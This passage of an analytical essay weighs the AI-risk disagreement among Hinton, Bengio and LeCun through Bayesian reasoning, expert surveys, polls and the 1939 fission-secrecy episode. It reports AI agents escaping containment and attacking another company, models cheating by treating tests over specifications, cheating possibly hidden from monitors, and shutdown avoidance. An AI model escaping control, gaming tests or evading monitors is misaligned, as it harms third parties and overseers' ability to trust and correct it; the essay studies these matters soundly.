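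LeCun's and Bengio's accounts of the incident are compatible, since bad containment explains how the agents got out and training may explain why they tried. LeCun's account is weakest where he says the agents did exactly what their makers had asked. OpenAI wanted them to take a test, not to attack another company. They did what they were asked only in the sense that they pursued the measured goal. Russell had warned in 2019 about this gap between what people want and what they tell a machine to do. LeCun is still right that good containment would have prevented the damage, whatever the agents tried.

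### What Bayes' rule implies

Bayes' rule tells people how to change their beliefs when they get new evidence. Let H be the worried view, roughly that AI trained by today's methods will escape human control as it becomes more capable, and let E be the July incident. Then

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds of H after the incident equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the incident was if H is true than if H is false.

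Suppose two people agree that the incident was three times as likely if the worried view is true as if it is false. One began by giving that view a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1, and moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. The other began at 1%, or 1 to 99, and moves to 3 to 99, or about 3%. Both have reasoned correctly and become more worried, yet the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to about 72.

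More evidence should eventually bring their estimates together. After five independent incidents of equal weight, the first person would be at 99.6% and the second at 71%. But incidents at a few companies that use similar training and containment methods are not independent. If poor containment caused all five, the last four would provide very little evidence beyond the first incident.

LeCun also has grounds to reject the factor of three. A flawed enclosure can let an agent out whether or not the worried view is true. If the incident was equally likely either way, the factor is 1, and someone who began at 1% should stay there. LeCun could even count the incident in his favor, because he expects small, visible accidents to come first and give engineers time to learn. A factor of one half would lower 1% to 0.5%, while a factor of three would raise a worried person's estimate. Two people can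 therefore apply the same rule to the same event and move in opposite directions.

The starting figures here are only illustrations, and Hinton's public statements would not provide a reliable figure. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quotes him as giving a 1% chance that AI will destroy humanity. He had told the BBC a month earlier that 1% was silly, and a month later he told Kennedy that the chance was "significant". One headline isn't much evidence that he changed his mind, but it's a reason not to read too much into small changes in his estimates.

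### Observations that could separate the views

To change minds, an observation has to be much more likely under one view than under the other. One useful test would be to put capable agents in a well-built sandbox, give them ordinary tasks and count how often they try to leave. If the attempts became more frequent as models improved, even though nobody had asked for them, LeCun would find it hard to blame the sandbox's design. If they were rare and became rarer, Bengio's explanation would look weaker. Another escape from a badly built sandbox would not be enough, because LeCun could still blame the design.

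Researchers could also test where instrumental goals come from by taking two copies of a model trained only to imitate text and training one with rewards on long tasks. If only that copy began to avoid being shut down, reward training would be the likely cause. If both did, the human writing they learned from would be a more likely cause. If neither did, even on difficult tasks that a shutdown would interrupt, LeCun's case would be much stronger.

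Both sides can find support in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which tested seven models on tasks where one software test contradicted the written specification. Five of the models cheated, and did so in 88% of the relevant runs. Some justified it by calling the tests "the source of truth". When the researchers added a sentence specifying which instruction had priority, none of the models cheated in 280 runs. In all but one of those runs, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. Two models made by Anthropic had followed the specification without the added sentence.

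LeCun could reasonably say that this is ordinary engineering, in which somebody finds a fault and fixes it, here by adding a clarifying sentence. But the researchers knew where the conflict was because they had put it there, and a developer can't clarify a conflict that nobody has noticed. The 280 clean runs also don't prove that the problem has gone, since they are compatible with a true cheating rate of about 1%. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out a million such tasks a day would see about 10,000 cases of cheating daily.

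*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. LeCun's view predicts such improvement. Bengio's view is also consistent with it, because training against a monitor can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. To tell whether models are cheating less or only hiding it better, evaluators would need a second detection method that the developers had never used in training. If that method also found less cheating, it would be good news and evidence against Bengio's forecast that the problem will get worse.

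The fact that no catastrophe has happened yet does almost nothing to settle the disagreement. Someone might think it equally likely that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 10% or zero. Ten safe years would be 90% likely on the first view and certain on the second, so they would lower that person's confidence in the first view only from 50% to about 47%. A catastrophe would settle the disagreement, but too late to be of use.

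### Whether LeCun should defer to his peers

In the autumn of 2023 the three laureates and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, argued about this on social media. Ng had accused large technology companies of lying about the risks to bring in regulation that would hurt their competitors. Hinton offered his departure from Google as evidence against such a conspiracy. LeCun wouldn't go as far as Ng. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "lying" was a big word and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", but that they exaggerated the danger and had "an unwarranted superiority complex". He also posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that people can disagree about important things and stay good friends.

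Hinton complained that LeCun could call the risk tiny only by giving huge weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of many equally qualified experts. Philosophers have long debated whether people should move toward the opinion of a peer who disagrees with them. In a standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates $43 per person while the other calculates $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, neither should be confident in their own answer until they check.

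Even people who accept this advice still have to decide how to combine two opinions. Suppose one expert says 50% and another says 0.01%. The first figure is close to Hinton's private impression, and the second stands in for someone as unworried as LeCun. The plain average is

(0.5 + 0.0001) / 2 ≈ 25%

The alternative is to average the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds are 0 for 50% and about −9.2 for 0.01%. Their average is −4.6, which converts back to a probability of about 1%.

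The plain average makes sense if one of the two experts has the right probability and nobody knows which. It barely changes with the second expert's degree of confidence, since replacing 0.01% with 0.0001% still gives 25%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if each expert has made a rough estimate from the same evidence, with errors in both directions. But it is very sensitive to extreme confidence. The same replacement would reduce the result from 1% to 0.1%, so an overconfident expert could dominate the average.

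Hinton says he lowers his public estimate to 10 to 20% out of respect for colleagues who see less danger. If his private figure were exactly 50%, his public one 15%, and all those colleagues' estimates 0.01%, he would be giving their opinion 70% of the weight on a plain average of the probabilities, but only 19% on an average of the log-odds. What it means to give peers equal weight therefore depends on how the estimates are averaged, and in this example Hinton would not be doing so on the log-odds average.

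In the bill example, the friends know they are equally reliable because they have divided many bills and checked the answers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are equally distinguished as inventors of neural networks, but none of them has a record of predicting catastrophes. Counting two votes against one does not help much either. Hinton and Bengio have worked together for decades and use some of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached the same conclusion separately.

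Still, Hinton's complaint weakens LeCun's position. Someone who is almost certain needs a reason to think that his peers are mistaken and that he is better at spotting the mistake. LeCun's reason is that they overestimate language models, but he has had to retreat from his claims about mathematics and software, which should have made him less confident. Outsiders who can't judge the technical arguments have even less reason to side completely with one expert. They may put the risk at 25% or at 1%, but they have no good reason to put it at zero.

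### Employers, money and regret

Each camp has an explanation for the other's beliefs. LeCun blames effective altruism and told Forlini that its followers in the AI companies suffer from "paranoia". His critics point to his employers. Such explanations imply predictions, which can be roughly tested against the dates in these three cases.

LeCun worked for Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 to 2025, and the company would have gained from light regulation and a public that wasn't worried about AI. But he had made the same argument about dominance by 2019, before chatbots were a large business, and he kept making it after he left, so his salary at Meta can't be the whole explanation. His statements since leaving are weaker evidence, though, because he went straight to a company of his own that also benefits if he is right about language models.

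Bengio changed his mind in early 2023, two years before he founded LawZero, so its funding didn't cause the change. But the funding could make it harder for him to change back. He wrote in his October essay that LawZero had a plan to secure "billions more", and it would be awkward to conclude that the danger had been exaggerated while raising that money.

Hinton has the least obvious financial motive. Google paid him while he was building neural networks, and he left before he became famous for warning about them. Like the others, he has a reputation at stake after years of interviews. An inventor might also find it flattering to believe that his invention could end the world, though there is no evidence that this influenced Hinton.

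Regret is an even less reliable explanation. According to Alpañés, Hinton partly regrets his life's work, and a critic could say he exaggerates the danger to make up for it. But Bengio says his own fear of having done harm made him play the danger down, and someone could say the same of LeCun. If regret can explain both alarm and denial, it doesn't help predict which a person will choose.

Temperament alone can't explain Hinton's shift either. As late as 2022, he and LeCun were both telling VentureBeat that critics were wrong to say deep learning had "hit a wall". Hinton's personality presumably didn't change in the next few months, but his opinion did. Temperament may have affected how each man reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the explanation has to include those systems.

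If a speaker's motives would lead him to say something whether or not it was true, then by Bayes' rule his saying it is no evidence that it is true. Motives are therefore a good reason to discount statements that rest mainly on the speaker's authority, such as LeCun's "zero concerns", Hinton's 10% or Bengio's confidence in LawZero. They have no bearing on arguments that other people can check. Russell's calculation about the coffee robot would be correct even if he had been paid to produce it, and LeCun's formula for errors in language models would rest on the same doubtful assumptions if he had never worked for Meta.

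## What other researchers believe, and what the public makes of the split

Two of the three laureates fear a catastrophe and one does not, but three people are a tiny sample of the field. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted more than 165,000 people who wrote AI-related papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024. Many researchers nearly as famous as the laureates hold opinions that fit neither side neatly.

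### Other honored researchers

Stuart Russell, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis joined Hinton and Bengio in signing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Russell wants governments to make developers prove that a system is safe before they release it. Sutskever and Hassabis are building the technology they warn about. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it aims to build superintelligence safely. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to learn as well as people was 5 to 20 years away, and that developers could no longer rely on making the same systems bigger. LeCun would agree with the second point. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies, the researcher Stephanie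 Chan named him among the AI leaders who have publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

John Hopfield, who shared the physics prize with Hinton, signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. After winning the prize in October 2024, he called recent advances in AI "very unnerving".

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, the method Bengio blames for teaching agents to cheat. In March 2025 Barto criticized companies for releasing software to millions of people without safeguards, which he compared to testing a bridge by having people use it. His complaint was about bad engineering, and LeCun has made similar complaints.

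Sutton's position is the hardest to classify. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models are a dead end, which LeCun also believes. But he thinks that digital intelligence, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed ordinary people, which is close to what Hinton fears. Sutton thinks people should prepare for this succession and need not regard it as a tragedy. He and Hinton disagree more about whether it would be bad than about what will happen, and no experiment on AI systems could settle whether it would be bad.

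Andrew Ng has been unworried the longest. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory helped develop an influential network for processing sequences, told the Guardian in May 2023 that the fears were misplaced and that most AI research aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier. Fei-Fei Li told the same newspaper that November that she was more concerned about "the risks that are here and now". In February 2025 she called for policy to be based on science, not science fiction. Li and Ng both opposed California's SB 1047.

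Ng and Hinton disagree about the risks, but after they spoke in June 2023, Ng wrote that they both thought AI scientists needed to reach a rough consensus on them, as climate scientists had done, to shape good policy.

Of these nine, Russell, Sutskever, Hassabis and Hopfield have clearly supported warnings about catastrophe, while Ng and Schmidhuber have clearly dismissed them. The ratio is again two to one, but it means little because a different list of honored people would give a different result.

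### The criticism that talk of extinction hides present harms

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, computer scientists who led Google's AI ethics team until disputes with the company ended their jobs, reject the choice between Hinton's and LeCun's positions. In March 2023, they and two researchers who had written an earlier paper with them on the dangers of language models replied to the letter asking for a pause. They argued that its supporters were worrying about hypothetical future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and holding companies responsible for the results.

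Researchers who focus on AI's present harms agree with LeCun that people exaggerate the danger of rogue AI and that a few companies have too much power, but they also want much stronger regulation, as Bengio does. They differ from both in arguing that attention is limited, so warnings about extinction draw concern away from people whom AI is already hurting.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophes and others headlines about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

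This is good evidence about newspaper readers. But even if Gebru and Mitchell are wrong about readers, they could be right about institutions, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money.

The usual reply is that many rules would help with both kinds of harm. A law requiring outside tests before release could cover both biased decisions and attempts to escape. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened this reply, because the attack on Hugging Face was a present harm to a company and also the sort of event that worries Bengio. The two agendas still compete in some places. For example, testing whether a model might seize power does nothing for poorly paid data labelers.

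### What surveys of researchers found

The most quoted figures for the whole field come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the fall of 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) took the survey. Each respondent got one of three questions about the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

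| Cause or period in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents put the probability at or above 10%, the bottom of Hinton's usual range. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The typical respondent in 2023 took the danger more seriously than LeCun does but did not share Hinton's wish for a slowdown.

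O'Donovan and colleagues seemed to find something very different. They emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Most of the researchers (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

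The two surveys are compatible because they asked about different things. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a similar ranking, with 86% thinking the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed.

The 3% figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, though the true share is probably a little lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't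 tell the full story". A fairer summary is that up to one researcher in eight named something related to advanced AI or its control as their main worry in 2024.

Support among researchers for slowing AI may have grown since 2023, when 35% of those surveyed preferred slower progress. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of the apparent increase could come from the wording, since the older question covered all AI and did not offer stopping as an answer.

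Researchers who study AI that improves AI are also divided. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about whether such systems would set off runaway progress and how soon.

### How wording and selection change the numbers

The second question in the table describes a special case of the first, because anything that happens because people cannot control AI also happens because of AI. Its probability therefore cannot be higher, yet its median answer was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but mentioning loss of control evidently made disaster easier to imagine.

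Grace and colleagues found an even larger effect when they asked about timing. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. In a related study they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

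Survey answers are sometimes misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. But as a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains, it had asked what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fit best. The institute corrected the report after readers complained.

Selection bias is harder to correct. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If none of the 85% who didn't respond would have given that answer, the true share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 38%, or about 6%. If all of them would have, it would be about 91%. The true share is surely nowhere near either extreme, but we can't show this from the survey without assuming something about the people who didn't respond. The problem is worse for O'Donovan and colleagues.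 They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analyzed came from only 4.3% of the people invited.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main AI research society, was among the researchers who did not answer the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he read the questions and declined because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many skeptics did the same, the survey overstated the field's concern.

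Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that her team paid participants and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm, so it is hard to believe that activists produced the result, although their answers can't show how many people like Dietterich are missing. Selection could even work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

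The survey teams have leanings too. AI Impacts belongs to the community that worries about existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues criticize that community for neglecting more immediate harms. Each team asked the question it found most important and got a headline that suited its outlook. This doesn't invalidate either survey, but the two are best quoted together.

Selection bias is strongest when people volunteer estimates in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. These people know the technology well, but they are in the news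 because their estimates are high. Audiences select themselves too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject already had a median estimate of around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers, who were asked a slightly different question.

Even a perfect survey would show only what researchers believe, not whether they are right. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but it took about three. That error is a reason to distrust their reassurances about timing, but it doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger.

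### Two clusters of opinion

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience to find out why researchers disagree, and got 111 responses (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical terms. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

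Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that somebody could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. LeCun would fit the first cluster and Bengio the second, except that LeCun wants to build machines with goals.

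Most respondents were less consistent than the laureates. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but newspaper accounts of two opposing camps leave out the people who hold both.

Field's most discussed result concerns familiarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term covers the instrumental goals on which Hinton's and Bengio's case depends. Respondents who knew less about safety concepts were also less worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always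 turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept.

He suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. That is plausible, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that supported the study.

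Unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's position. He argued about instrumental goals with Russell in detail in 2019 and still thought the danger imaginary. Field's own experiment also suggests that more reading wouldn't change opinions much. Field gave respondents a short passage, either a warning by Russell or an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely moved. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

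Researchers have been closer to LeCun on how far existing methods can go. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that these methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's society in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Both surveys predate the achievements of 2026, and the answers might be different now. But they show why a single count of the field is misleading, because the same researcher can side with LeCun about language models and with Bengio about precaution.

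### The Munk Debate

Members of the public are more likely to see two experts argue than to read a survey of researchers. In June 2023, two of the laureates, Bengio and LeCun, took opposite sides at the Munk Debate in front of a paying audience in Toronto. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell).

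The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterward. The organizers award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

A change of three percentage points in one audience is very weak evidence that either side persuades better. It is also a net figure, so 3% may have changed their minds, or 20% may have moved one way and 17% the other. The more interesting result is that most people still believed in the danger after hearing a Turing laureate call it imaginary.

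### What happens when people learn that experts agree

Research on climate change offers better evidence about perceived consensus. Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. Psychologists have proposed that correcting this mistake would also change what people believe about the climate and, eventually, which policies they support. In a typical experiment, one group reads that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, a control group reads something else, and both answer the same questions.

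Bojana Večkalov and colleagues tested the effect of telling people about the scientific consensus in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 participants. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of the people who read the message and the control group, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The message reduced misperceptions of the consensus with a d of 0.47, which means the average person who read it would perceive the consensus more accurately than about 68% of the control group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. The effects on beliefs about climate change itself were only 0.06 to 0.10, or about 52 to 54%. The message had no direct effect on support for public action.

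Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 when they pooled 43 experiments on contested scientific subjects. Telling people that scientists agree had an average effect of 0.55 on how much consensus they perceived, but only a slight effect, 0.12, on their own belief in the facts. Both figures use a measure almost identical to d.

Other experiments have tested what happens when journalists give unequal sides equal space. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. These participants saw less difference between the questions on which economists largely agreed and those on which they were split, even though they could see the true counts. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) found that an article giving climate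 contrarians equal space lowered readers' estimates of the consensus, but that explaining beforehand how such misleading arguments work could prevent this. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) told Americans about different levels of scientific agreement on an environmental problem and found that even modest dissent reduced support for regulation.

If these results applied directly to AI, LeCun's dissent would greatly affect how much agreement people perceive and have a smaller effect on what they want governments to do. But there are several reasons to doubt that the results apply directly.

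Climate communicators can truthfully say that nearly all experts agree about something that has already been measured, but experts have no such agreement about AI catastrophe. An honest communicator would have to say that about half of the researchers who answered one survey in 2023 put the risk at 5% or more, and nobody should expect that to persuade the public as well as "97% of scientists agree". Because experts are divided, a debate with two speakers on each side is also much less misleading about AI than about the climate. It might even represent the field fairly, since 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster.

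People may also react differently to expert disagreement when the subject is a possible disaster. Doubt about the cause of warming makes waiting seem reasonable, but someone who hears that half the engineers expect a bridge to collapse will not be reassured to hear that the other half disagree. On the other hand, opinions about AI are newer than those about climate change and less tied to political parties, so a clear message from experts could change them more.

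The experiments on AI risk described here tested headlines and arguments, so they don't show how the founders' disagreement affects public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about catastrophe increase concern about it, and Field's respondents were experts rather than members of the public. Researchers could test the effect directly by telling some people that Hinton and Bengio are worried, telling others the same thing but adding that LeCun disagrees, and asking both groups about the risk and about policy.

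### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

Americans were already worried about AI before the events of 2026. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it would probably escape human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). By then the laureates had been arguing publicly for two and a half years, and LeCun's side had not persuaded most people.

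The topic then became much more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views online and Hubinger publicly supported him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how numbers that researchers had discussed among themselves for years suddenly reached ordinary people, who took them as a safety alarm. A poll the same month, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

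The change from 53% to two-thirds may not reflect growing concern, because the first poll asked how *likely* destruction was and the second asked about the level of *risk*. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance could answer "unlikely" to the first and "moderate" to the second without changing their mind. Polls that repeat a question are better for measuring change. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Most of that increase came in the months when ChatGPT spread, Hinton left Google and LeCun began to contradict him. So the split didn't stop concern from growing, although concern might have grown more without it.

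The polls can't separate the laureates' influence from that of other events. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes the alarm of September 2026 to a series of incidents as well as to new warnings from researchers. Anyone who read about the attack on Hugging Face had a reason to worry, whether or not they trusted Hinton over LeCun.

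CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it, which is close to Hinton's position. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

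About as many wanted the government to protect workers. A truck driver from Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He could want AI development to slow for that reason, regardless of which laureate is right about extinction.

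## What authority Bohr and the Asilomar organizers had

Andrew Ng's hope that AI scientists could shape policy by agreeing about the risks has two famous precedents, Niels Bohr's campaign over nuclear fission and the 1975 Asilomar meeting on gene splicing. Letters, cables and reports from the time give much less support than popular accounts do to the idea that eminent scientists can secure restraint by agreeing. Bohr, a physicist with enormous prestige, is remembered for trying with his colleagues to stop governments from misusing fission, but he changed hardly any government's decisions. The biologists at Asilomar, who are remembered for making gene splicing safe, got rules that held even though they disagreed openly.

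### The secrecy effort of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with no job, led the physicists' attempt at secrecy. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*. Since 1933 Szilard had worried about a chain reaction, in which a neutron makes a nucleus release two or more particles that go on to break up other nuclei. Leading British physicists thought the idea unworkable. They had reason to, since nobody then knew of a nuclear reaction that behaved this way, as the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace (2014) in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. In January 1939, news arrived of uranium fission, which might be such a reaction.

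Whether a chain reaction could sustain itself then depended on how many neutrons each fission releases. If that number is ν, and a fraction f of those neutrons split another nucleus, each round of fissions is k = νf times as large as the one before. After n rounds the reaction has changed by a factor of kⁿ, so it dies away if k is below 1. If f were 0.3 (an invented figure), two neutrons per fission would give k = 0.6 and the reaction would stop, while 3.5 neutrons would give k = 1.05 and it would grow. Szilard wanted to keep the value of ν from Germany.

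On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, that scientists might have to withhold results on fission, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had already answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

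The Columbia physicists found the neutrons independently, as German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the results secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality but agreed to accept a majority decision, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf proposed to the French by cable that physicists still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington.

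Szilard and his friends tried to recruit Bohr while he was visiting the United States. Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought it hard or impossible to keep important results from military experts. Teller later recalled him insisting that secrecy must never enter physics. Bohr nevertheless drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing, though he apparently didn't mail it at once. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, wrote that the group "enlisted Niels Bohr's cooperation", which is accurate but suggests more support than Bohr gave.

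Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already publicized similar work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect and asked again. Joliot cabled, "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought bombs were many years away. They expected that papers passed around four countries would leak. They also feared that competitors would publish first, which could lose them funding for nuclear power research.

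The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible to them. This is the best evidence that prestige could have made a difference in 1939. But Fermi and Bohr both had doubts about the plan, and a letter from either would not have removed Joliot's other reasons for publishing.

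On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, so the French had made a chain reaction look easier than it was. According to Weart, their paper prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government and led German scientists to write to theirs. It may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

### Why secrecy worked in 1940

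Szilard kept trying to stop publication of sensitive results after the war began. In February 1940 the editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate (1940), agreed to hold back a paper in which Szilard calculated that a reactor built from uranium and carbon would probably work. Fermi and a student then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. He agreed only when George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, made the same request. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they could never get enough of.

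Szilard's private requests still failed to stop some publications. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, unaware of its importance, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a better way to keep sensitive fission papers out of print. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and in the spring of 1940 he argued for censorship at a committee meeting of its research council. As chairman of a new subcommittee on uranium, he asked journal editors by letter to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His group circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the rest.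 Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the delayed papers eventually, in a book or some other form, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

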